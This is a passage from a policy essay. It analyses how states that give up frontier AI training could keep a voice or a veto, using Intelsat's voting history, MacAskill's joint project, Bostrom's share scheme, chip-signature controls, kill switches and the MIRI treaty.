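Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly the 8.5% that the United States needed after 60 days. A united Europe could therefore delay the first global system by two months but couldn't stop it. Even to delay it, the Europeans had to stay united, because any one of Britain, France or West Germany could end the delay by siding with the Americans and the three non-European allies.

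Europe was also likely to lose its power to block decisions on the other reserved matters, such as prices and the committee's rules of procedure. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European allies could supply the 12.5 points without any European votes. Europe's blocking power therefore depended on who joined later, and a state negotiating over an AI project might overlook this kind of risk if it checked only the vote shares on the day it signed.

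Forethought reports that the committee took most decisions unanimously, so it is hard to say how much the list of reserved decisions affected outcomes. The United States did get what it cared about most. Intelsat adopted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which poorer countries could use with simpler ground stations, instead of the lower, moving satellites that AT&T had been developing.

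### The promise to renegotiate

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The treaty required the committee to report by 1 January 1969 on permanent arrangements, and the United States to convene a conference within three months of the report. Any permanent arrangements had to give every member "an opportunity of contributing to the determination of general policy". All sides expected the American lead to shrink and Europe to bargain from a stronger position later. American negotiators saw the promise to renegotiate as a concession in exchange for control in the meantime, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

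The treaty didn't promise other members a larger share of the votes. Its interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so a stalled conference would have left the United States with its majority.

The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington in February 1969. The members settled the text of a new agreement in May 1971, and it came into force on 12 February 1973, about three years after the target date of January 1970. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new agreement could take effect only after two-thirds of the interim members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, had joined. The United States still held more than half the quotas, so it could have stopped the agreement by staying out.

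The United States accepted a large loss of control over Intelsat. Under the 1973 rules, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system, and the board divided any excess equally among the other governors. Substantive decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes.

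On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States and two allies. The United States needed three other governors to block a decision, and at least three others with 26.7% of the votes between them to pass one. Comsat also lost its role as manager when its last contract ran out in 1979. By contrast, IMF members raised a voting threshold that decade to preserve the American veto.

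Intelsat is therefore a case of a leading state giving up control that it could legally have kept. This was easier because the United States had already chosen the technology and built the network by 1969, and its commercial stake in satellites was modest. It also still wanted foreign goodwill in the Cold War, and if it had kept its majority, a Europe with better technology might have left to build its own system. France and Germany launched a regional satellite in 1974, and a European network began operating in 1982. The recipients had accepted a weak share of control while keeping the means to reduce their dependence on Intelsat.

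AI could reverse nearly all of these conditions. Washington gave up long-term influence for short-term influence because it expected the early decisions to matter most and its lead to decline. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make that trade if its dominance grows over time. A state that had stopped its own frontier training would also find it much harder to build a rival system if the talks failed. The promise of 1964 was believable largely because power was expected to shift towards those who received the promise.

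### MacAskill's joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He describes the plan as a tentative best guess that is probably wrong in its specifics, and says it is part of research he does not currently intend to pursue.

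The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have companies that are essential for making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip industry, to make it easier for China to join later. He presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, so he does not propose it.

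Members would invest in the project and stop frontier training outside it, except with its permission. Private companies would do the development work under contract, as they did for Intelsat. The project would own the resulting models and divide its equity (ownership shares that bring profits and usually votes) as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity (%) | How it gets the shares |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Invests as a founder |
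| The eight other founders together | 15 | Invest as founders |
| All countries in good standing | 10 | Receive them for not training frontier models |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23 | Buy them in stages |

A simple majority would settle ordinary questions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include the values and rules that developers train the AI to follow, the release of model weights, and deployment. A draft treaty attached to the proposal adds others, such as the choice of contractor, who may join, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty.

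Voting rights would be useless if one country could seize the project, so MacAskill also wants to put kill switches in the data centres and divide the model weights among the founders.

### What the votes would allow

Suppose first that every share carries a vote. The United States has 52%, so it decides every ordinary matter alone. It can also block every major one, because a major decision needs 66.7% and the others have only 48% between them.

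Washington needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The eight other founders hold 15, which brings the nine to 67%, just over the threshold. If all nine agree, the other shareholders can't block them. If one of the eight with an average share dissents, the remaining founders hold only about 65% and need a little outside support.

The allies' power comes mainly from the founders' rule. It requires the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four can block a decision. If the eight allies split their 15% equally, four of them would hold just 7.5% of the equity. The four chip-making countries could therefore stop a deployment on their own, and so could the four allies in the intelligence-sharing group, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

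But Washington would need to win over only one member of such a group, because the group is just large enough to block a decision. If each of the four members had a 25% chance (an invented figure) of giving way under pressure, independently of the others, all four would hold out about 32% of the time.

The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' rule, which would remove most of the protection the main proposal gives the allies. Even all eight allies voting together could not block a decision unless outsiders with more than 18% of the votes joined them. This may be a mistake, as MacAskill calls the document a work in progress.

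Companies and individuals could buy equity but not vote with it, and MacAskill does not say whether the two-thirds requirement would count all equity or only voting shares. If only voting shares counted and companies bought 22 of the 23 points on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the 78 remaining votes, exactly two-thirds. It could then meet the requirement alone, and the founders' rule would be the only check on it. The same would be true at the start, before other countries had bought any shares.

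### What is on the reserved list

The project would need a two-thirds majority to deploy a model, so a deadlock would leave the model undeployed. Cautious allies could therefore hold back a dangerous model without having to persuade anyone. This is a stronger position than poorer states have under the Montreal Protocol, where a deadlock leaves existing limits in place.

A deadlock over enforcement works in favour of the United States. The draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, so Washington could use its 52% to stop the project from acting against it. An ally that caught the United States running a secret project would have to rely on its own measures, including the kill switches.

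Starting a training run is not on the list of reserved decisions. The draft does require development to follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for building more capable models and needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. Within those conditions, however, Washington could decide alone whether and when to train the next model.

It is also unclear whether "deployment" covers the use of a model inside the project. An AI system that helps design its successor could shift the balance of power without being released to customers. If such use counts as an ordinary matter, the allies could veto a product's release but would have no say over the research that worries them most.

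In Intelsat after 1973, the chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive. The governors, with one vote each, could overrule the chairman by a two-thirds majority of those voting. MacAskill's draft has no equivalent rule for deciding which questions are major. If a simple majority decided, the United States could remove a decision from the reserved list whenever it needed to.

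Amendments are major decisions too, so Washington could also block any change that reduced its share. The draft requires permanent arrangements to replace the interim ones within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. It doesn't specify how members would adopt them or what would happen if members failed to agree. Another of MacAskill's notes, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), defends this delay on the ground that people will design better institutions after more thought and with advanced AI to help them. They may, but by then the leading state may no longer need anyone's agreement. A forgoing state would therefore want the interim rules to expire or its own voting share to rise automatically.

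### States that only stop training

Most countries would not be founders. Under the draft, they would be asked not to attack members and not to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, though the project could change that limit. In return, a country in good standing could buy access to the project's openly available models, trade in AI-related products and receive some of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

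The project would distribute half of the 10% equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, a state of 50 million people would receive about 0.06% of the equity. For every $100 billion in profit the project paid out, that state would get about $56 million, a little over a dollar per person. This would be substantial only if AI brought in trillions, which is quite possible on MacAskill's assumptions.

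Shares given to a country for abstaining would bring it almost no influence even if they carried votes, because a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment and the country would have invested nothing. China could buy shares as an ordinary member, but it couldn't block a major decision even if it bought all 23% on sale.

MacAskill's plan thus offers China, whose programme would be the most valuable to stop, roughly what it offers a state with no programme. *AGI and World Government* explains that he is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power and would reassure them with benefits and guarantees of sovereignty. The power shift problem applies in full to these promises, though they could probably persuade a state to hold back if it had little chance of competing anyway.

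### Shares instead of seats

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting foreigners buy into AI companies instead of setting up a project between governments. In the fullest version, a single publicly traded American company develops AGI. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rivals of the United States, may buy shares up to a high limit, such as 20% for any one country.

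Bostrom would partly separate profits from votes by creating several classes of share. In his illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or C, and the company could reserve Class C for key parties.

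A hypothetical company has 900,000 Class A shares with 900,000 votes, 99,000 Class B shares with 990,000 votes and 1,000 Class C shares with 1,000,000 votes. The holders of Class C own 0.1% of the company and cast about 35% of the votes. A country that bought 200,000 Class A shares would receive 20% of the profits and cast about 7% of the votes.

Such a country would have a large stake in the company's success but little control over its decisions. Even a majority of the votes would not override the American government, which could block a product or halt the development of more advanced models. A majority also might not prevent a deployment that Washington demanded, because the United States already has laws for compelling companies to serve national defence. Bostrom wants American leaders to promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares, and to put those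 promises into laws and treaties. He also hopes that influential American and foreign investors would defend the company's property because they owned part of it.

The plan relies on property law that courts already know how to apply, needs little public money and could start at once, since foreigners can already buy shares in several large AI companies. Bostrom also argues that it would spread ownership more widely than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. But he concedes that shareholding at present is "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts", though it might make those efforts a little less urgent.

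Shares could still be useful as part of a larger bargain. They have a market price, so a forgoing state could track their value and sell if it lost confidence, at least until a crisis made everyone want to sell. Governments might prefer an Intelsat-style project for tax reasons, as Bostrom mentions. The United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits, whereas a treaty could exempt the members' shares from tax.

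### Consultation and the right to leave

Belfield, who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement, also describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. He considers giving each government a veto, an equal vote, or a vote weighted by its contributions. All of these risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he thinks it more likely that the United States would make the decisions after notifying and consulting the others.

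The allies would still have some bargaining power. They could negotiate terms before joining, object during the project and withdraw if it went badly. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot and then deciding on each new generation of chips and models separately, every one or two years on current trends. An ally could refuse to pay for any new generation. But the data centres would be in the United States and its security agencies would protect them, so an ally that left would probably leave much of its investment behind.

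Consultation would also make some abuses harder to hide. To plan a training run together, partners would need to know when it would begin, how long it would last and what data it would use. Belfield argues that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a project like this, because the United States would struggle to win over its allies and the companies in secret. That reassurance depends on the allies learning about the plans. NATO's planning group gave its members similar access to information without giving them control over American weapons.

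The three designs differ most in what happens when Washington wants to deploy a model and its partners don't.

| Design | Who settles ordinary questions | Who could stop the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's joint project | The United States, with 52% of the votes | Any four founders, if the founders' rule applies |
| Bostrom's open investment | The company, under American law | A majority of the voting shares, unless Washington compels the company |
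| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, after consultation | Nobody, though allies could object or leave |

### Whether a short list is enough

MacAskill thinks that other countries can get most of the benefits of an international project from real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that letting the United States run everything else makes the plan more feasible and less likely to become bureaucratic. Intelsat's history supports the idea that this approach is faster. The US government had hardly thought about the international terms when Congress passed its satellite law in August 1962, but it had a signed agreement two years later. It kept the number of negotiators small and postponed the hardest questions.

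A limited voice could also matter a great deal if things went very badly. MacAskill worries that the first project to build AGI might gain so large an advantage that it became a world government in practice. Several democracies with some control over it could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. He considers moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies much more important than moving from a coalition to the whole world, because the first step adds roughly a hundred million people's views to one person's, while the second multiplies the number represented by only about ten. A government outside the coalition could accept this argument about humanity's future and still see no reason to trust the coalition with its own country's interests.

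There is little evidence that the United States would agree. MacAskill says that US membership would become more likely if the country's leaders came to believe that AI progress was about to accelerate dramatically, but he thinks they probably won't. Since he wrote that, the US government has spent much of 2026 opposing new international AI bodies that would have had far less power than this one.

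The features that make the plan attractive to Washington also make it less informative to everyone else. MacAskill remarks that other countries' threats might not need to be very credible, because the demands on the United States are "not particularly onerous".

In the ten-decision version of the worked bargain, an exploiting leader gained 30 from the forgoing state's abstention. It lost 26 if others vetoed its most valuable decision and 1 for each of the other nine. If the forgoing state can veto only the most valuable decision, the exploiter still comes out 4 ahead, so it will grant the veto as readily as a sincere leader would. The list of reserved decisions would have to include five of the smaller ones as well before the exploiter lost more than it gained.

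Even so, a veto over that one decision, if it held, would remove 26 of the 35 points that the exploiter hoped to gain by ignoring its partners. A short list of reserved decisions can protect the partners well without making the leader more trustworthy, provided it includes the right decision. For a state that fears what a more powerful model would do to the balance of power, that decision probably comes before deployment, when the leader chooses whether to train the model or use it to build the next one. Adding frontier training runs and internal use to MacAskill's list would do more for the allies than several extra points of equity, but it would make Washington much less likely to sign.

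## Vetoes that work through chips, data centres and supply

A vote in MacAskill's joint project protects the allies only while Washington accepts the result. Half of the project's data centres would stand in the United States, and a leader that obeys its partners for years may still ignore them on the decision it cares about most. Several researchers have therefore looked for vetoes that would still work if the leading state no longer wanted to keep its word. These would act on chips, data centres and the factories that supply them, all of which frontier training needs.

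### Chips that need other countries' signatures

In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting the veto inside the chip. Every AI chip would come with a security processor in a tamper-resistant casing. This processor would check computations against a set of rules and block any that broke them, such as training a model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests. It would accept new rules only if they carried the digital signatures of the agreement's approvers, probably major states or groups of states.

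Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would lock unless the approvers had signed a new set. A government therefore couldn't avoid a stricter rule by declining to install it, or free its chips by announcing that it had left the agreement. It would have to make new chips without the security processor, which would give the others time to react. NATO's dual-key arrangement also required two governments to consent, but it covered only the weapons on an ally's own launchers, whereas every new AI chip in the world could require these signatures.

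An approver's power to block depends on what happens when the approvers disagree. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all of them must sign new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones. The table compares three ways of handling extensions, assuming that the current rules permit frontier training and that any new rule needs every signature.

| Who can extend the current rules | Who can block a stricter rule | Who can halt frontier training |
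|---|---|---|
| Any one approver | Any one approver | All the approvers together |
| A majority of approvers | Any one approver | Half of the approvers |
| Only all the approvers together | Any one approver | Any one approver |

If one approver or a majority can extend the existing rules, requiring unanimity for new ones mainly helps the least cautious approver, which can veto every new restriction while training continues under the old rules. A forgoing state would want extensions to require unanimity too, or the first rules to forbid frontier training.

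Aarne and Petrie write that the second arrangement might come about if governments responded to a major accident by banning all computations above a moderate size and then signing exceptions one at a time. Any approver could then stop a new frontier run by not signing its exception, while hospitals and businesses kept using the systems already allowed. Aarne and Petrie also consider allowing the rules to be loosened but never tightened, so that nobody has to fear abusive rules later. That would be a bad deal for a forgoing state, because the approvers could not add a restriction when a new danger appeared.

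The approvers could also vote. If a new rule needs *k* of *n* votes, a member can block it alone only if the others hold fewer than *k*, so it needs more than *n* − *k* votes. With nine votes and six needed, a member with three can't block, because the other six are enough, so it needs four. Aarne and Petrie write that *n* − *k* votes would be enough, which is one too few.

They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block alone, since a hostile majority might write a rule that slowed one country's chips or forced it to share its technology. In the nine-vote example, where a rule needs six votes, if the United States and China each took four, the one vote left for everybody else would never matter. The two leaders could pass any rule without it, and neither could reach six with it. If seven votes were needed and three groups held three votes each, any group could block, so every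 rule would need all three to agree. A forgoing state that accepted a vote in such a system would have to check the threshold and the other members' votes as well as its own.

An approver could use its power to refuse an extension for blackmail. If it had found a way round the controls on its own chips, it could refuse to sign anything and leave everyone else's chips locked. If there were three approvers and extensions needed a majority, any two could threaten the third in the same way. Aarne and Petrie point out that some people might welcome this, because a group of approvers could use the threat to demand safer development or a fairer share of the benefits. A forgoing state lacks roughly this bargaining power in every body it can join today.

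A threat to shut down all AI computing would be hard to believe because it would hurt the country making it. Aarne and Petrie propose that if a government refused to sign, chips would return to a baseline set of rules instead of locking. The baseline would always allow small computations, and a generous version could allow most uses other than frontier research. A refusal would then block the next model without cutting off computing for hospitals, so governments could more easily carry it out. But a good baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware. Meanwhile, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting chips for AI research under the veto and exempting chips that run existing models, if the two can be told apart.

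Smaller states would not get signatures of their own, since every additional approver makes agreement slower. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could act as one approver. The group would need its own voting rule, and a state with one vote among forty could easily be outvoted when it wanted to object. A leading state would also know which members to lobby for the group's approval.

### Kill switches and divided weights

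MacAskill's project, which Forethought describes, uses two simpler devices. The first, if engineers can make it work, is to encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part. Unlocking the model would take two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four could block it. This would protect a finished model only until the founders unlocked it, because the project would then need a working copy to serve its customers. Ordinary security would have to protect that copy. Dividing the weights also would not stop a country that seized the data centres from training a new model in them.

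The second device, the kill switch, is meant to deal with that. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches in the project's data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, the United States would face vetoes from eight other countries, any of which could also use its switch by mistake. If each of the nine founders had an independent 1% chance each year of using its switch by accident or for a bad reason, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9% in a year and 60% in ten years. The project could require several founders to act together, but then the United States might need to win over only one of them to keep the data centres running.

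A 2026 Forethought essay on how middle powers can avoid domination proposes a similar kill switch for a different bargain. The allies would keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in return for continued access to American frontier AI. Washington might cut off that access once it had superintelligence and no longer needed their chips, so the allies would hold kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if it did. The essay proposes this as a late step, once governments have grasped how much is at stake.

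Such a switch protects allies' access to AI rather than giving them a say over its development. Allies holding it could also threaten to stop a training run, but destroying the data centres would be a drastic way to object to one model. By contrast, an approver that declined to sign an exception could change its mind the next day. A switch that can only destroy is therefore more useful against a seizure of power than against a risky experiment.

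*AI 2040*, a plan for the two leading states from the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, centres on mutual destruction of this kind. It is offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the aim as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. If the deal broke down, each side could disable the computing power the other had built since signing it. Either the rival would control kill switches, or the new data centres would be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the idea is that a rival could destroy data centres there without bloodshed.

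Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique, describes an arrangement in which American chips in Mongolia need China to keep sending encrypted "continue" messages, and Chinese chips in Canada need the same from the United States. It raises three doubts about this arrangement. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and a very fast burst of AI progress might be over by then. The cheater might also protect its data centres before the other side could act. The most serious doubt is that the other side might choose not to act.

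If the United States broke the deal and China responded as planned, both countries would lose their new data centres, and the plan would also expose much of their newest industry. If China didn't respond, it would keep everything and join the race. By the critique's figures, mutual destruction would also reduce China's computing power relative to the United States from more than half to about a tenth, because both countries would keep older reserves and China's are small. China would carry out the threat only if it still feared a reckless race more than it feared losing, and a new leader might not.

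In the worked bargain, an exploiting leader would grant a veto only if it expected to evade it more than one time in seven. If a kill switch would work 95% of the time and its holder would use it 80% of the time, it would stop the leader in only 76% of cases, so an exploiter would agree to it as readily as a sincere leader. The forgoing state should probably accept it anyway, because on the same numbers it can expect the benefits about 86% of the time and needs only 62.5% for accepting to be worthwhile.

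Destroying a data centre might also start a war. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that *AI 2040* treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both have governments with interests of their own, and that exposing infrastructure to attack does not necessarily make relations stable. The plan is also weak on voice. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that it explains in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's computing power, but not how the two would make decisions. Without an agreed way to settle whether a particular model is too dangerous, a government that objected to one would have to choose between protesting and destroying the other side's computing power.

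### A limit that also binds the leaders

All these devices assume that the leading states go on building frontier AI, with or without others' consent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods, wants the leading states to stop as well. The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would set the same limit for every member and ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. MacAskill's project would ask for permission only above 10²⁷, a thousand times more.

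The limit is below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would not. Members would also have to put every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft gives almost all the power over these limits to two states. An executive council, consisting at first of the United States and China, decides by consensus, so either member can veto new limits proposed by a technical body. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limit alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. An American and a Chinese inspector must also each give written approval at the site before any training run above 10²² operations can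 begin, wherever it takes place.

| Question | United States | China | Any other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it block a permanent change to the limit? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it stop another country's monitored training run? | Yes | Yes | No, except through the technical body |
| Can it propose an amendment? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the council need not adopt it |
| Can it stop the council from lifting the ban? | Yes | Yes | No |

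Other members would attend a review conference every three years, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions. The council could also admit new members, but MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two leaders. Most states would therefore rank as consulted on the ladder of voice. Yet the leaders would have to stop too, which stronger seats often fail to secure. A state that mainly feared the next frontier model might do better with this treaty and no vote than with a vote in a project building that model. A deadlock in the council would also leave the ban in force.

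The bargain favours the United States and China, even though it sets a single limit. Countries could keep using models they had trained before the agreement but could not retrain them on a large scale. Both countries would therefore keep their advantage, and a state without a comparable model could not build one. The United States and China could also lift the ban together whenever they agreed that it no longer suited them. Every additional council member with a veto would make that harder, which gives other states a good reason to ask for a council seat before they sign.

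Under the agreement, states other than China also have to rely on restraint they can't enforce. A member leaving would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. The draft allows members to respond to illegal AI development with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks. China might credibly threaten these against the United States, but Kenya could not. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches, chips that need licences from several countries, and data centres in third countries as ways to make leaving harder, but include none of them in the draft. If other states held some of the licences, they would have a physical veto over a breakout as well as a place at the review conference.

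### Supply that other states already control

Some states hold a possible veto that nobody has to grant them. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. MacAskill's note for Forethought lists threats that such states could make to persuade Washington to share control of its frontier AI. They could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or sell them to China instead. Other countries could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on American projects.

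Taiwan or the Netherlands could create a serious shortage alone, whereas four of MacAskill's founders would have to agree to block a deployment. A halt in Taiwanese exports would affect the United States from the next delivery, but a Dutch refusal to ship new machines would limit production only gradually, because existing factories would keep running. In both cases the leader would keep the chips it already had, so a supply cut-off can delay larger future training runs better than it can stop one in progress.

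Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply the United States but also rely on it for their defence, much as West Germany did when it could have expelled the American weapons on its soil. The Forethought essay argues that middle powers' threats are credible only if they are really willing to turn to China, and admits that this is far outside present politics. A Taiwanese government could hardly make such a threat. The Netherlands is in a better position, though its chipmaking machines contain American parts, which Washington could threaten to withhold.

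Whoever controls supply will use it for their own purposes. Friedman expects the states along the chip supply chain to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and industrial profits. A forgoing state with no chip industry can't assume that Dutch or Korean interests will match its own, and would have to offer these states something in return for acting on its behalf. It might promise to buy from them, or to join them in resisting American retaliation.

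One proposed solution to that problem is a coalition of middle powers that commit to penalties in advance. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to countries that refused to join a system for verifying limits on AI, and would restrict imports of AI services from them. The penalties would rise by agreed steps as a country came closer to superintelligence, ending in complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence. They would all act at the same time, so a superpower couldn't easily single one out for punishment.

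The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The first condition is fairly easy for rich countries to meet. The second requires about 1.6 billion people, and the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have fewer than 800 million. India could make up the difference. Without India, the coalition would need several large developing countries, which would want something in return.

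The coalition's sanctions would hurt its own members before they did much harm to anyone else. A member would give up American AI services that its companies used every day, while a neighbour that stayed out would keep them and enjoy the same protection if the coalition succeeded. This gives each government a reason to let others go first. The 20% threshold reduces the problem, because nobody has to act until enough have joined, but members would still be tempted to leave once the sanctions began to hurt them.

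If the coalition worked, it could give its members more influence than any seat now on offer. One superpower might join to put pressure on the other, which most of the world would then isolate. But the coalition's designers concede that timing is critical. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, it may accept almost any temporary economic loss to build it, and the coalition would have to use force or give up. A threat of force against a nuclear power would be dangerous to carry out and hard to believe.

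### Whether the hardware can be trusted

No state could use a chip-based veto today. Scher and colleagues report an earlier estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable state, though weaker versions might be ready within months. They had seen no significant progress in the year or so since, so in November 2025 they still expected it to take another two to five years. Factories would then need time to produce new chips, or engineers would have to add the controls to old ones. Until then, a forgoing state would have to rely on inspectors, who can report a violation but can't stop the computation.

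A veto-holder must also believe that the controls have no backdoor. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs are too weak, because their makers did not build them to withstand attacks by governments. They suggest that the countries involved could design the system together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, two rival groups of countries could each supply a security processor, and the chip would work only if the two processors' outputs matched. A state in neither group could then trust the chip as long as it didn't expect the two groups to collude. That is a reasonable assumption about Washington and Beijing on most matters, but less so if both want to keep everyone else out of frontier AI.

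Random checks at the factory would help. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors thoroughly examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips and about a 95% chance of catching a batch of 3,000. Such checks work best against cheating on the scale of a frontier training run, which takes many thousands of chips, and less well against the theft of a finished model, which might require very few.

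Chips that already exist are a separate problem, and so is any project that other countries don't know about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust that others have no hidden projects. It suggests banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines and tracking the location of all AI chips. A veto over declared data centres would be worth little if the leader did its most important work elsewhere, and it might encourage this by making the declared ones less attractive.

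If one state secretly defeated very secure chip locks, everyone else's chips would still obey the rules, and the cheater could refuse to sign any change that would release them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement in which countries only verify one another's conduct would probably be more stable than one that locks the rules into the chips, because under verification alone, if one side cheats, the other can immediately resume its own programme.

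This reasoning applies to two rivals that can both resume their programmes. A state that has given up its programme gains little from learning quickly that the leader has cheated, because it has nothing to restart. Such a state needs the lock more than China would, but has less power to insist on one. The lock would help it most if the approvers could release the other chips quickly after a violation, but any such release would also give a leader a way to escape the rules.

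Countries could also abuse a working veto to punish an approver for a trade dispute or a war, and Washington's order of June 2026 shows how quickly a government will cut off other countries' AI when it can. Aarne and Petrie want participating states to limit the controls to genuine threats to international security, keep them off personal devices and write these limits into national law. They also suggest that chips could accept an operating licence from any one of several major states, so that a country could lose its computing power only if all of them refused it. This would protect countries well against bullying, but a forgoing state could not stop a leader whose ally kept signing licences. Negotiators would have to choose whether the rule favours chip users or objecting states.

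### Why a leading state might agree

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would end the United States' lead in AI. Aarne and Petrie think governments would accept anything like their system only if they came to see some AI as comparable to nuclear weapons in power and danger. In April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed cybersecurity experts, a Fox Business interviewer asked President Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch. He answered "there should be" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). His answer did not imply that the Japanese or Dutch government should control such a switch.

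A leading state still has some selfish reasons to accept a veto. It might want to make a preventive war less likely, and Patell and Guest point out that Washington sometimes arranged its Cold War nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its chances of winning. A shared veto would also restrain China, so an American government that doubted it would win the AI race might give up some of its own freedom to limit China's. It would have much less reason to agree if it expected to win easily.

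Aarne and Petrie expect a leader to offer a smaller concession first. It might use the same hardware to guarantee that its systems would not threaten other countries' sovereignty, while keeping its lead. They suggest that lagging states may do better to refuse and use their remaining leverage to demand a balance of power, because by the time some unforeseen weapon appears they may be too far behind to object. A leader unwilling to accept kill switches for the sake of good relations might accept them to get its next shipment of chips, as long as it still needed the shipment.
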